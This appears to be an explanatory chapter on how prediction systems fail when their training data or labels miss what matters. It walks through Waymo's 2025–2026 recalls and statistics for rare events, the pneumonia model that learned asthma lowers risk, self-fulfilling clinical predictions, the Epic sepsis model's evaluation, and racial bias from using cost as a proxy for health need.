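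Waymo told NHTSA in its filing that, in the May entries, the software put too much weight on avoiding other dangers on the freeway "and/or" did not recognise the construction zone. That wording leaves open how many of the seven cars had each problem. The two problems need different repairs. If the software failed to recognise the zone, its training data may have had too few such closures, and more examples might help. If it recognised the zone but treated another hazard as more important, engineers would have to change how it weighs hazards against each other.

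Waymo stopped freeway driving again the next day. The first version of its recall report, which it sent to NHTSA on 17 June, only outlined the repair. Waymo began returning to freeways on 25 June, and by the second version, on 2 July, it had updated all its driverless cars. The new software was better at recognising construction zones, gave them more weight relative to other hazards, and slowed the car if it might already be in one. Waymo also improved its advance information about planned closures and let remote staff do more to help a car that had entered one.

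### November 2026

On 6 November 2026, NHTSA opened a recall query covering 2,895 Waymo cars to determine whether an earlier recall had solved the school bus problem. Most of the incidents it identified happened after Waymo finished the update in November 2025, according to Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026). NHTSA kept the total number of incidents confidential, according to Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026). Waymo replied that it had received no citations since March.

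The update may have reduced the rate of incidents even though most of them came after it. The faulty release was in wide use for only about two months before the update, while nearly a year had passed since. If there had been 10 incidents in those two months and 12 in the next twelve months, for example, most would have come after the update even though the monthly rate had fallen by 80%. Still, any incident in an updated car shows that the update did not solve the whole problem, and NHTSA wants to find out what caused the later ones.

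Meanwhile the freeway repair had failed. On 5 November (date from Long Beach Post, *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways*, 2026), three Waymo cars entered a construction closure on Route 101 south of San Francisco. The next day another car tried to overtake highway patrol vehicles that were deliberately slowing the traffic behind them. It drove briefly onto the shoulder before the police blocked its way (Rivers, *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*, 2026).

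California's Department of Motor Vehicles banned Waymo from the state's freeways from 11 November, citing an "imminent hazard to public safety". Paoletto (2026) reports in *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning* that the department said it acted because Waymo's cars had repeatedly entered active construction zones. The ban will last until Waymo shows that it has corrected the problem, according to Technopolis News' *California orders Waymo to halt freeway rides nationwide* (2026). Waymo also stopped freeway driving in Phoenix, Miami and Austin, the other areas where it had offered it.

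On 19 November Waymo filed two more recalls. One covers closed freeway lanes. Rivers counts eight incidents between 1 October and 6 November and three more on 9 November. Waymo reported no collisions or injuries from these incidents and did not yet have a permanent repair.

The other recall followed a collision and concerns police officers and emergency workers who direct traffic by hand. A Waymo car obeyed an officer's directions, but something temporarily blocked its view of the officer, according to Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026). The software may have dropped the instruction once the officer was out of sight, much as Uber's software discarded Herzberg's earlier positions, but the published account does not cover this. Waymo finished updating its cars on 6 November, before it filed the recall.

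### What a clean record can prove

Suppose that a fleet has met a certain situation n times and has never made a mistake. Let p be the chance of a mistake at each encounter, and suppose that the encounters are independent. The chance of getting through all of them without a mistake is then (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound on p is the value at which this chance falls to 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so

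p ≈ 3/n

By the rule of three, a fleet that has stopped correctly for all 1,000 school buses it has met could still have a failure rate as high as 0.3%. At that rate, a fleet that meets 1,000 stopped school buses a week would illegally pass about three a week.

The same rule applies to miles. If a type of failure never occurred in Waymo's first 100 million miles, its true rate could still be as high as three per 100 million miles. The fleet drives two million miles a week, or about 104 million a year, so the failure could happen about three times a year.

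Even this bound is too optimistic for most rare situations, because it uses total mileage as n. A mile on an empty road provides no evidence about how a car behaves near a stopped school bus. For that situation, n should be the number of stopped school buses the fleet has encountered, which could be small even after 100 million miles.

Past driving is evidence about how the cars will behave only if the software also stays the same. Waymo passed 100 million miles in July 2025 and released the faulty software in August. Its cars' correct handling of school buses before then was evidence about the old prediction method. The count had to restart from zero for the new method, unless Waymo had used it to rerun the old encounters in simulation.

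### Situations the fleet has never met

The rule of three works for a situation that someone has thought to count. The Good-Turing estimate, named after the mathematicians I. J. Good and Alan Turing, deals with situations that are not yet on anybody's list. It uses the number of types seen exactly once to estimate how often new types will turn up:

chance that the next encounter is of an unseen type ≈ N₁/N

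Here N is the number of encounters so far and N₁ is the number of types that occurred only once. Suppose a developer sorts 10,000 unusual encounters into types and finds 120 types with a single example each. The estimate is 120/10,000, or 1.2%, so about one in 83 further encounters will be of a new type.

To see why this works, imagine removing one encounter from the record and asking whether its type still appears in the rest. For 120 of the 10,000 encounters it does not, so each of those would have been new if it had come last. More formally, let pᵢ be the probability that an encounter is of type i. The probability that the next encounter is of a type still unseen after N encounters is, on average,

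Σᵢ pᵢ(1 − pᵢ)ᴺ

and the average value of N₁/N is

Σᵢ pᵢ(1 − pᵢ)ᴺ⁻¹

The sums differ only by a factor of (1 − pᵢ) in each term. Common types contribute almost nothing to either sum when N is large, and the factor is close to 1 for rare types.

More driving lowers the estimate, but slowly if many types of situation are rare, because new types keep appearing for the first time as old ones recur. After another 10,000 encounters, the developer might have 180 types with one example each. Doubling the number of encounters would then have lowered the estimate by only a quarter, to 0.9%.

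The 1.2% is not a failure rate, because cars may handle many new situations correctly and many others are harmless. The figure also depends on how people define a type of situation. If the developer groups closed ramps, coned-off lanes and police roadblocks as "road closures", fewer types will have a single example and the estimate will fall, even though the cars drive exactly as before. The choice of Martian terrain classes affected measured accuracy in the same way.

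Both formulas assume that encounters are independent and come from an unchanging source, and Waymo's record violates this assumption in several ways. Multiple cars running the same software release may come to the same closure within hours, which is why 12 of the 13 construction-zone entries in the June recall fell on two days. If encounters come in groups of ten that succeed or fail together, 10,000 encounters without a failure amount to only 1,000 independent trials, and the upper bound rises from 0.03% to 0.3%.

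Grouping also makes the Good-Turing estimate too low. If seven cars encounter the same unusual closure on one day, the record contains seven examples of that type, so the type no longer counts as seen once. Changes of season and expansion to new cities cause a further error, because driving through a dry year in one city provides little evidence about floods in another. Neither formula accounts for this distribution shift.

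### New software, remote help and staying away

New software is the only Waymo repair that lets a car handle the situation by itself. It can also reach the whole fleet quickly. The school-bus update took 13 days to roll out, and the construction-zone update about two weeks. But cars kept passing school buses illegally after the first update, and by October they were again entering closed freeway lanes despite the second. In both cases Waymo corrected the fault it had identified, but cars then failed in similar-looking situations, perhaps for other reasons.

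Remote assistance lets a person judge situations that engineers did not foresee, but only if the software flags its own uncertainty. The Phoenix cars did not recognise the closure signs, so the signs did not trigger a request for help. The person must also answer correctly, which did not happen in Austin, and quickly enough. A car can wait for an answer beside a stopped bus, but stopping in a freeway lane is dangerous. Demand for help is also uneven, because a situation that the software cannot handle may affect many cars at once.

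Withdrawal is the most reliable of the three, because a car that never uses freeways cannot enter a closed freeway lane. It narrows the car's operational design domain, the conditions in which its driving system may operate, which can include types of road, weather and times of day. The flood restrictions are less reliable, because Waymo has to predict where water will collect.

While the fleet stays off freeways, it also gathers no driverless experience of freeway closures, so Waymo has to find examples in simulation, on closed courses or in cars with human drivers. The gap in the cars' abilities remains and will matter again when they return. This may be part of what happened in the summer of 2026, when Waymo went back to freeways five weeks after the May entries.

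Waymo did not always take its cars off the road. The Austin district asked it to stop driving from 5:20 to 9:30 a.m. and from 3 to 7 p.m. until it could guarantee that its cars would obey the law. Waymo refused, Ekbatani reports. It already believed that the November update had made its cars better than human drivers around school buses, according to Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025).

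### Waymo's crash record

Human drivers are a low standard for comparison because many of them also pass stopped buses illegally. Cameras on Austin's buses record a little over 7,000 illegal passes a year, nearly all by human drivers, while Waymo cars made 24 in about five months. On 12 January, five other vehicles passed the same bus that the Waymo car passed. These totals don't show which group is better, because Austin has far more human drivers than Waymo cars. A fair comparison would measure how often each group illegally passes the stopped buses it encounters, and Waymo has not published the figures behind its belief.

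Waymo has published crash comparisons that put its rate of serious crashes 95% below that of human drivers, a figure that Rivers quotes. It also reported twelve times fewer injury crashes involving pedestrians, a reduction of about 92%, as Bloomberg Government noted in *Waymo Plans Software Recall to Address Bus Incidents* (2025). In March 2025 the technology site Ars Technica reviewed the crashes that Waymo had reported to regulators and attributed the vast majority to human drivers, according to BGR's *Waymo Issued A Huge Safety Recall On Its Self-Driving Cars*. This gives Waymo some outside support, but the review was about who caused the crashes, so it does not confirm either figure. It also came before all five recalls.

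The recalls are consistent with Waymo's figures. Passing a school bus without hitting anyone does not add to a crash count, and even a serious weakness in a rare situation hardly changes an average over many millions of miles. Waymo's cars could well be much safer than human drivers overall but worse in construction zones.

Waymo's cars also crash in more familiar situations. On 23 January 2026, one struck a child who had run out from behind a double-parked SUV near a school in Santa Monica, causing minor injuries, according to NHTSA's *Investigation PE26001*. Children running into the road are a well-known hazard, and the comparison with human drivers includes crashes like this one.

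The lack of collisions so far is weak evidence that the cars are safe in rare situations. Eleven cars entered closed freeway lanes in October and November without a collision, but at 95% confidence, that count can't rule out a collision risk of up to about 24% per entry (1 − 0.05^(1/11)). The true risk is probably much lower, because the cars can still detect people and obstacles in a closed lane. But road crews work in these lanes, and when one car enters by mistake, others running the same software may do the same.

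## A pneumonia model and the treatment its records left out

In the 1990s, researchers in Pittsburgh used patient records to predict which people with pneumonia were likely to die, so that doctors could admit those at high risk to hospital and treat the others at home. The records left out the treatment that every patient had received. Some of the researchers' models learned that patients with asthma were less likely to die of pneumonia. That was true of the patients in the records, but apparently only because hospitals had treated people with asthma so intensively. A doctor who relied on such a model might have sent home patients who badly needed care.

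### The records and the models

Cooper, Aliferis and colleagues (1997), in *An evaluation of machine-learning methods for predicting pneumonia mortality*, compared eight prediction methods. Their data covered 14,199 adults hospitalized with pneumonia in 1987 and 1988 at 78 hospitals in 23 US states. From more than 250 recorded items, clinical experts chose 46 that might be linked to death, such as age, existing illnesses (including asthma), blood tests and X-ray findings. None of the 46 was a treatment. The label was whether the patient died in hospital within 60 days, and about 11% did.

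The researchers trained eight models on 9,847 patients and tested them on the other 4,352. The models included logistic regression (a standard statistical method that adds up weighted inputs), a neural network and a program that learned if-then rules. Each model picked the patients it rated most likely to survive, and the researchers counted how many of those had died. When the models picked about 30% of the patients, fewer than 1.5% of them had died. The eight error rates were within one percentage point of each other whether the models picked 10% or 60% of the patients. More data of the same kind would hardly have helped, because the neural network's errors stopped falling noticeably after about 3,000 training cases.

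Cooper and colleagues knew that the records did not quite fit the purpose, because every patient in them had been in hospital. They stated that using the predictions to decide whom to send home meant assuming that a patient with a very low risk of dying in hospital would also have a very low risk at home. Ambrosino, Buchanan and colleagues (1995), who applied the rule-learning program to the same data, gave the same warning.

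As a precaution, they also penalized the program more for calling a patient who had died "low risk" than for calling a survivor "high risk". When the first error was weighted 30 times as heavily as the second, the program put 35% of the test patients in the low-risk group, and only 1% of those had died. But calling an asthma patient "low risk" still counted as correct if intensive care had saved that patient, so the precaution gave no protection against this error.

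### How a readable model exposed the rule

The account of a rule about asthma comes from *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015), not from either of these papers. Rich Caruana had worked on the earlier study, and he and his co-authors recall that the rule learner produced a rule that asthma lowers the risk of death. The rule was easy to spot and delete.

The neural network was the most accurate model, with an AUC of 0.86 on one of the project's data sets, against 0.77 for logistic regression. The AUC is the chance that a model gives a higher risk to a randomly chosen patient who died than to a randomly chosen survivor, and guessing gives 0.5. The team assumed that the network had learned the asthma pattern too, and knew several ways to remove it. One was to change the labels of the asthma patients to "died", which would have made the model safer but put false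 labels in its ground truth. But nobody could see what else the network had learned. It might have learned that pregnancy lowers the risk, if hospitals also treated pregnant women more aggressively. The team decided not to use the network on patients and went ahead with logistic regression, in which they could change the weight on asthma directly.

In 2015 Caruana and colleagues returned to the 14,199 patients with a newer kind of readable model. It adds up separate contributions to the log-odds of death:

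log-odds of death = β₀ + Σⱼ fⱼ(xⱼ) + Σⱼₖ fⱼₖ(xⱼ, xₖ)

Here β₀ is a baseline, each fⱼ is a curve for one input variable, and each fⱼₖ covers a pair of variables. The pneumonia model had 46 single-variable terms and 10 pair terms, and a doctor can view each one as a graph. If the asthma term were −0.5 (an invented value), it would multiply the odds of death by e^−0.5, or about 0.61, lowering a risk of 11% to about 7%.

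This model had an AUC of 0.858, compared with 0.843 for logistic regression. Random forests and boosted trees, whose results are hard to read, had AUCs of 0.846 and 0.849. Making the model readable therefore did not reduce accuracy on these data. The asthma term was again negative, but an expert can set it to zero or redraw it so that asthma raises the predicted risk. The graphs also showed lower risk for people with chronic lung disease or a history of chest pain, which the team in the 1990s had not noticed. Caruana and colleagues suspected the same cause as for asthma but had not yet investigated it.

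### How well the evidence supports the treatment explanation

The pattern is well supported, since several kinds of model found it, but the explanation for it is weaker. Caruana and colleagues write that hospitals usually sent pneumonia patients with asthma straight to intensive care, and that this care brought their death rate below average. That is medically plausible, and a doctor from the original project helped them with the data. However, they don't report how many asthma patients went to intensive care, and readers cannot work this out from the 46 variables.

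Other explanations also fit. Doctors may have admitted people with asthma for milder pneumonia, which would mean the asthma patients in the data were less ill to begin with. People with asthma may also have sought help sooner. Part of the negative term in the 2015 model could come from overlap between variables, because another variable counted each patient's existing illnesses, including asthma, but this overlap would not explain the rule learner's result.

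How dangerous the rule was depends on which explanation is right. If intensive care kept the asthma patients alive, sending them home could have killed many of them. If they were mostly less ill, it would have done less harm. The records cannot show which is right, so the claim by Caruana and colleagues that people with asthma are at much higher risk outside hospital rests on medical knowledge.

### Past care and a new decision

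An invented example shows how large the error could be if the treatment explanation is right. Suppose that pneumonia kills 5% of asthma patients who receive intensive care and 20% of those who do not, and that 90% receive it. The records then show a death rate of

0.9 × 5% + 0.1 × 20% = 6.5%

which is well below the 11% for other patients. A model trained on these records gives asthma patients a low risk, and a hospital that follows it sends them home. Without intensive care, 20% of them die. Among 1,000 asthma patients, that is 200 deaths instead of 65.

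Every label in this example is correct. A held-out test would also have given the flawed model a better score, because the test patients received the same care as the training patients. A model that predicts 6.5% for the asthma patients in the test set has an average squared error on them of about 0.061. Predicting 20%, the correct figure for patients at home, raises the error to about 0.079. A developer who relied on test scores would therefore choose the first model, which dangerously understates the risk for patients at home.

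The model answers the question of how often such patients died under the care they used to receive. The hospital needs to know how often they would die under the care it is now considering. To write the difference down, let Y₁ stand for death if a patient receives the treatment and Y₀ for death if the same patient does not. Let π₀ be the share of patients with inputs x who received it in the past, and π₁ the share who will receive it under the new policy. If nothing else changes, then

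change in death rate = (π₁ − π₀) × [p(Y₁|x) − p(Y₀|x)]

For the asthma patients this is (0 − 0.9) × (5% − 20%), or 13.5 percentage points, which raises the rate from 6.5% to 20%. The prediction is therefore safe to use only if the decision does not change treatment or the treatment has no effect.

Treatment is an unrecorded variable here, like the planting date in the crop example. But the hospital changes the mix of treatments itself by acting on the prediction, whereas the wet spring changed the mix of planting dates independently of the crop model. Strictly, the treatment is a mediator, because asthma leads doctors to give it and it then affects survival. People often call it a confounder, which is a variable that influences both an input and the outcome.

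### Predictions that make themselves true

The asthma error would eventually have become visible, because three times as many of these patients would have died as the model predicted. But other harmful models keep looking accurate. In *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (2025), van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues worked out when this happens. They call a model self-fulfilling if its AUC stays the same or rises once doctors act on it, and harmful if some group of patients then does worse than before.

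The main example is a hypothetical cancer centre that wants to give less radiotherapy to dying patients because of its side effects. It builds a model that predicts six-month survival from how fast a tumour grows, and reserves radiotherapy for the patients with the best predicted survival, who have slow-growing tumours. But fast-growing tumours respond better to radiotherapy, so the centre withholds it from the patients it would be more likely to help.

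In an invented example, half the patients have slow-growing tumours, and 60% of them survive for six months with or without radiotherapy. The other half have fast-growing tumours, and 40% of them survive with radiotherapy and 20% without it. The model's AUC is 0.60 when everyone receives radiotherapy. It rises to 0.71 after the centre stops treating the fast-growing tumours, because the two groups' survival rates are now further apart. A hospital that monitored only the AUC would conclude that its model had improved. Harmful policies also sometimes raised the AUC by more than 0.1 in simulations for the paper's 2023 preprint.

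A falling AUC is just as hard to interpret. It would fall if a hospital stopped treating asthma patients who needed treatment, but it can also fall because a model works well. *Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models* (Balcarcel, Mehta and colleagues, 2025) describes a model that warns of dangerously low blood pressure. If doctors respond to the warnings and prevent the low blood pressure with fluids and drugs, the warnings look like false alarms.

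Van Amsterdam and colleagues also examine calibration, which means, for example, that about 10% of patients given a 10% risk have the outcome. They prove that a model that is well calibrated both before and after doctors start using it has not changed any outcomes. This follows from the formula above, because if the death rate for each kind of patient stays the same, either treatment did not change or the change made no difference. Such a model can still be useful for telling patients what to expect.

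These proofs cover a simple setting, with one yes-or-no input and a past policy of treating either everyone or no one. They show that accuracy after deployment can mislead, but not how often it does in real hospitals, which are more complicated.

Retraining can make a self-fulfilling prediction worse. Balcarcel and colleagues imagine a model used to decide who may receive ECMO, a scarce treatment in which a machine adds oxygen to the blood outside the body. The model estimates that a patient with failing lungs and a past stem-cell transplant has a 9% chance of survival, just under the hospital's limit of 10%. The hospital withholds ECMO and the patient dies. After enough of these deaths, a retrained model estimates the chance at 0%. The new labels are as accurate as the old ones, but the earlier model helped produce them. *Artificial intelligence and medical futility* (2026) suggests giving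 less weight to outcomes that earlier predictions influenced. The estimates would then worsen more slowly, but the model would have less data to learn from, and hospitals would have to record which decisions a prediction had influenced.

### A sepsis model measured before treatment began

Treatment can also mislead when the records include it. Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection, and early treatment saves lives. The Epic Sepsis Model, which many US hospitals use, calculates a patient's risk every 20 minutes from the electronic health record. Its inputs include whether the patient is on antibiotics, which doctors often order because they already suspect sepsis.

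*Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment* (Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues, 2024) tested how much a sepsis prediction model adds to what doctors already know. The study used 77,582 hospital stays at the University of Michigan from 2018 to 2020, of which 4.9% involved sepsis. In 85% of the sepsis cases, staff had ordered antibiotics, fluids, a blood culture or a lactate test before the patient met the formal criteria. For each stay, the researchers took the model's highest score up to a cutoff time, and they varied that cutoff.

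| Scores counted | AUC | Sepsis cases flagged | Flagged patients who had sepsis |
|---|---|---|---|
| until discharge | 0.87 | 79% | 16% |
| until the patient met the sepsis criteria | 0.62 | 38% | 8% |
| until the first such order, if that came earlier | 0.47 | 20% | 5% |

By the strictest measure, the model did no better than chance, since a flagged patient was about as likely to have sepsis as any other patient in the study. The higher figures come from scores the model produced when treatment had often already begun and a warning was of little use.

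Not all of the drop comes from the model's reliance on doctors' suspicions, because less information is available early in a stay. Patients had a median of 22 orders on record at the first sign of treatment and 79 when they met the criteria. To separate the two effects, Kamran and colleagues built a simple model that used vital signs, nursing scores, demographics and past visits, but no orders. Its AUC also fell, from 0.60 to 0.51. The Epic model's AUC fell further, from 0.62 to 0.47, which suggests that it relied partly on what doctors had ordered. The method may also have exaggerated the drop, because it used each patient's highest score, and patients without sepsis often stayed for days and so probably had more scores.

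The study covered one medical centre and did not measure whether the alerts changed patients' care. In *Epic's AI sepsis model faces hurdles, study finds*, an Epic spokesperson told Becker's Hospital Review that hospitals with different workflows had published evidence of better patient outcomes. The study's findings and the spokesperson's claim could both be true, because a late alert may still prompt staff who have been slow to act.

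The labels may also have a timing problem. In *Sepsis prediction models are trained on labels that diverge from clinician-recommended treatment times*, 153 clinicians read descriptions based on eight real sepsis cases and said when they would start antibiotics. On average, they chose a time 7 hours before the patient met Sepsis-3, a common definition of sepsis that many models use as their label. A model could predict that label several hours ahead and still be too late to help.

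### Recording treatment, causal models, expert review and trials

Recording who received intensive care would fix the pneumonia data only if the patients who did not receive it were otherwise like those who did. In the invented example, a model could then learn that the death rate is 5% with intensive care and 20% without. But if doctors had withheld intensive care from the mildest tenth of cases, and 2% of those patients had died, the model would learn that intensive care raises the death rate from 2% to 5%. Recording the place of treatment would not have helped in 1997 either, because every patient in the database was in hospital and the entry would have been the same for all of them.

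Causal modelling tries to correct for such differences between patients. It can be used for what Balcarcel and colleagues call prediction under intervention, which estimates a patient's outcome under a stated treatment instead of under whatever care similar patients received. One technique weights each patient by the inverse of the chance that a similar patient would receive the same treatment. If only one asthma patient in ten went without intensive care, each of those patients counts ten times, so together they represent the whole group. The method requires a record of everything that influenced both the doctors' choice and the outcome, such as how ill the patient looked. It also requires some patients of each kind under each treatment. Cooper and colleagues planned to use a newer data set that included people treated at home, which would have met the second requirement but not necessarily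 the first.

Expert review of a readable model is cheaper, and it exposed the asthma rule. It works when a learned pattern contradicts something the experts know, but a false pattern that looks medically sensible would probably pass. The results for chronic lung disease and chest pain went unnoticed for about two decades, even though the original project included doctors and readable models. Some models are also too large to review. The same 2015 paper describes a model of hospital readmissions with more than 4,000 terms, too many for anyone to check carefully. And an expert who deletes the asthma term still doesn't know the correct value. In the invented example, the model without that term would give asthma patients a risk of about 11%, still far below the 20% they would face at home.

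A randomised trial measures the effect of the new decision directly, so it does not depend on anyone having recorded the right variables. Cooper and colleagues thought it would be unethical to assign pneumonia patients to home or hospital at random, since some severely ill people would end up at home. They proposed randomly choosing which doctors received the model's advice, then comparing deaths, serious complications and the number of patients treated at home. Doctors could still overrule the model, and many would presumably have admitted an asthma patient whatever it predicted.

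Van Amsterdam and colleagues recommend the same design. It is the best of the four remedies for deciding whether to use a model, but it is expensive, and Balcarcel and colleagues note that a trial can take years, by which time the model may be out of date. A trial can also miss harm to a small group. If one pneumonia patient in 20 had asthma, the 13.5-point rise in their death rate would add only about 0.7 points to the rate for all patients, and better care for others could hide that increase. To detect the harm, the researchers would have to plan before the trial began to include enough asthma patients and count them separately.

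## A health programme that used cost to stand for need

The pneumonia researchers had the label they wanted, which was whether each patient died, but no record of treatment. Other developers cannot get the label they want. Many US hospitals run programmes that give extra help to patients with the greatest health needs, but no database records need. One widely used commercial model predicted patients' future medical costs instead. Less money was spent on Black patients than on equally ill white patients, so by predicting costs accurately, the model ranked Black patients lower.

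The evidence comes from Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019), in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations*. They had access to material that outside researchers rarely see, including the model's inputs, label and scores, and the patients' later health. Their paper does not name the product, but the Star Tribune's *Regulators probe racial bias with UnitedHealth algorithm* (2019) identifies it as Impact Pro, which hospitals buy from Optum, a division of the insurer UnitedHealth Group.

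### How the score chose patients

The programmes, known as high-risk care management, provide dedicated nurses and extra primary care appointments to patients with complicated illnesses. Places are expensive, so hospitals want to give them to the patients who will benefit most. Nobody can observe that benefit directly, because it depends on how the same patient would do with and without the programme. Hospitals assume that the patients with the greatest needs will benefit most, and the developer assumed that future cost was a good measure of need.

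The model's input variables came from a year of insurance claims. They included age, sex, type of insurance, diagnoses, procedures, medications and detailed costs, but not race. The label was the patient's total medical spending in the following year. At the hospital in the study, patients who scored above the 97th percentile automatically qualified for the programme. For patients who scored above the 55th percentile, the hospital asked their primary care doctors to consider enrolling them.

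There were sensible reasons for choosing cost. Insurers already record it for every patient, sicker people generally cost more, and the programme was partly meant to save money. Cost was also the industry's usual choice. The Society of Actuaries compared the ten most widely used models of this type by how accurately they predicted cost.

Obermeyer and colleagues studied primary care patients at a large academic hospital from 2013 to 2015. Their main sample had 6,079 patients who identified as Black and 43,539 who identified as white. All had insurance, so a lack of coverage could not explain the differences the study found.

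### Equal scores, unequal illness

At the 97th percentile of the score, Black patients had an average of 4.8 active chronic illnesses, 26% more than the average of 3.8 for white patients. Laboratory results and blood pressure readings also showed that Black patients had more severe diabetes, high blood pressure, kidney failure and anaemia, and higher cholesterol, than white patients with the same scores.

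Checking the model against its own label, cost, would have found almost nothing wrong. At the median score, Black patients had later costs of $5,147 a year and white patients $4,995. In the top 5% of scores, the figures were $35,541 and $34,059. The model was about equally well calibrated for both groups, and if anything it slightly underestimated the costs of Black patients.

Black patients also had higher bills on average than White patients, at $8,442 a year compared with $7,540, so a simple comparison of spending would not have revealed the problem either. But they were sicker, with an average of 1.9 active chronic illnesses compared with 1.2. Black patients cost $1,801 a year less than White patients with the same number of illnesses, and $1,144 less than those with the same specific illnesses.

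The study does not establish why less is spent on Black patients than on equally sick white patients. Obermeyer and colleagues suggest that insured patients may still lack transport, time off work or child care, and that some doctors treat Black patients differently or have not earned their trust. Knowing which of these causes matter most would help improve care, but any of them would make cost understate need.

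To estimate how many patients this affected, the researchers simulated a correction. They replaced white patients just above the 97th percentile with sicker Black patients from just below it, until the Black and white patients near that threshold were equally ill. The proportion of patients above the threshold who were Black rose from 17.7% to 46.5%.

The 46.5% that the paper's abstract presents as the result of remedying the disparity is not a forecast of what a better model would do. The simulation used illnesses recorded in the year being predicted, which would not be available to any model in advance. It also replaced white patients only with Black ones, whereas a fairer ranking would bring in some sicker white patients too. Training on a different label had a smaller effect.

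### Need multiplied by access

A simple equation shows how this happens:

recorded cost = need × access

Need here means the cost of all the care a patient's illness requires, and access means the share of that care the patient gets. In an invented example, two patients each need $10,000 of care a year, but patient A gets 90% of it and patient B gets 60%. Their records show costs of $9,000 and $6,000, so a model that predicts cost perfectly ranks A well above B. If the programme takes everyone with a predicted cost of at least $9,000, a patient with B's access must need at least $15,000 of care to get in.

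As with the crop records, more data of the same kind would not help. Random errors in the bills would tend to cancel out over many patients, but poor access always lowers the cost of patients like B. A held-out test set has the same fault, so a correct estimate of B's need, $10,000, would count as a $4,000 error.

The hospital's data allow a very rough estimate of the size of the effect. Assuming the number of chronic illnesses measures need exactly, Black patients' care would have cost about $8,442 + $1,801 = $10,243 a year if they had had the same access as white patients. Their actual care cost about 82% of that.

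*The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness* (2018) describes label bias (measurement error in the label) as perhaps the most serious obstacle to fair machine learning, and says it has no perfect general solution. Errors in the inputs are easier to handle. If an input means different things for two groups, developers can include group membership in the model or train a separate model for each group, and the model can learn from correct labels how to interpret the input. If the label is biased, either approach could make matters worse, because the model could learn one group's lower spending more exactly.

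### Whether fewer inputs would help

Leaving out race did not stop the model from learning that some patients receive less care, because past costs and procedures reflect access as well as illness. If the inputs had shown only how ill A and B were, the model would have predicted $7,500 for both, the average of their recorded costs. That figure understates their need, but the model would have correctly ranked them equally.

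Zanger-Tishler, Nyarko and Goel (2024), in *Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink*, worked out when removing an input helps. Let Y be the quantity a developer wants, Y′ the proxy label, X the inputs already in the model and Z an additional input. If the model's prediction is linear in Z, and

Cov(Y, Z | X) and Cov(Y′, Z | X) have opposite signs on average,

then leaving Z out lowers the average squared error in predicting Y. Their main example is arrest as a proxy label for crime. Suppose that two people have the same number of past arrests but only one lives in a heavily policed area. That person probably committed fewer offences, because each was more likely to lead to an arrest, but is also more likely to be arrested again. Adding the neighbourhood to the model therefore improves its predictions of arrest and can worsen its predictions of crime.

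The same can happen with medical costs. If two patients had equal bills last year but one lives far from any clinic, that patient was probably sicker. A model that knows the distance may still predict lower bills for that patient next year. But a developer who has no measure of need cannot calculate the first covariance, so the decision to drop an input usually rests on an assumption.

Some evidence suggests that a model trained on cost can avoid the illness gap between Black and white patients. Rode and Leida (2020), in *Testing Milliman Advanced Risk Adjuster models for racial bias*, tested two models that predict cost for patients in Medicare, the US public insurance programme mainly for people over 65. The models do not use past costs and make little use of procedures. Rode and Leida compared 135,247 Black patients with the same number of white patients of similar ages. Among patients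 in the top 3% of scores from one model, white patients averaged 21.7 chronic conditions and Black patients averaged 21.5. With the other model, both groups averaged 22.1.

Rode and Leida think that leaving out past costs helped. It may have, but their sample also differed from the hospital's in a way that could also explain the result. Black and white patients had almost the same number of recorded conditions overall (9.4 and 9.3), and Black patients cost about 7% more in the year the models were predicting. By this measure, cost did not understate Black patients' needs. To separate the two explanations, someone would have to train models with and without past costs on the same patients. The test was also run by Milliman, the consulting firm that sells the models, and counted only conditions that a doctor had recorded.

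### Three labels compared

Obermeyer and colleagues tried changing the label. They trained three new models on two thirds of the hospital's data and tested them on the rest. The models had the same kinds of inputs, again without race, and differed only in what they predicted. One predicted total cost, another predicted avoidable cost (the cost of emergency visits and hospital stays), and the third predicted how many chronic conditions would flare up during the year.

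The table shows what the 3% of patients with the highest scores accounted for under each label.

| Label used in training | Share of total cost | Share of avoidable cost | Share of active chronic conditions | Black patients in the group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 16.5% | 18.7% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| Avoidable cost | 14.2% | 21.5% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
| Chronic conditions | 12.1% | 18.2% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

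Training on chronic conditions instead of total cost nearly doubled the share of Black patients among those selected. This group accounted for 41% more of the chronic conditions and 27% less of the spending than the group selected by cost, but almost the same share of avoidable cost, the spending that a care programme has the best chance of preventing. A hospital that wanted to save money would therefore have lost little by choosing the fairer label.

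Doctors had the final say over many patients but corrected very little of the error caused by the wrong label, perhaps partly because they also had to follow eligibility rules. Of the patients who enrolled, 19.2% were Black. Choosing at random among patients with similar scores would have given 18.3%, and choosing those with the most predicted chronic conditions would have given 26.9%.

### Diagnoses depend on access too

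The number of chronic conditions is still a proxy label. A condition enters the record only if the patient sees a doctor who diagnoses it. Suppose patients A and B each have five chronic illnesses, and the chance that a doctor has diagnosed each illness is 90% for A and 80% for B. Their expected counts are then 4.5 and 4. This difference is much smaller than the difference in their costs, but it is in the same direction.

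*Designing Equitable Algorithms* (2023) illustrates the problem using diabetes data from NHANES, a US health survey that asked people whether a doctor had ever diagnosed them with the disease and also gave everyone a blood test. The researchers trained a model to predict a doctor's diagnosis from age, weight relative to height, and race or ethnicity. They then compared its predictions with a better label, which counted people as diabetic if either the blood test or a doctor said so. The same predicted risk corresponded to different rates of diabetes in different racial groups, even though the model had race as an input. One likely reason is that people from minority groups are less likely to have been diagnosed.

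The main finding about the care programme still holds despite this weakness. If doctors miss more illnesses in Black patients, the true gap at equal scores is wider than 4.8 to 3.8. But the proposed fix is less certain, because a model trained on diagnoses will underestimate the needs of anyone whose illnesses go unrecorded.

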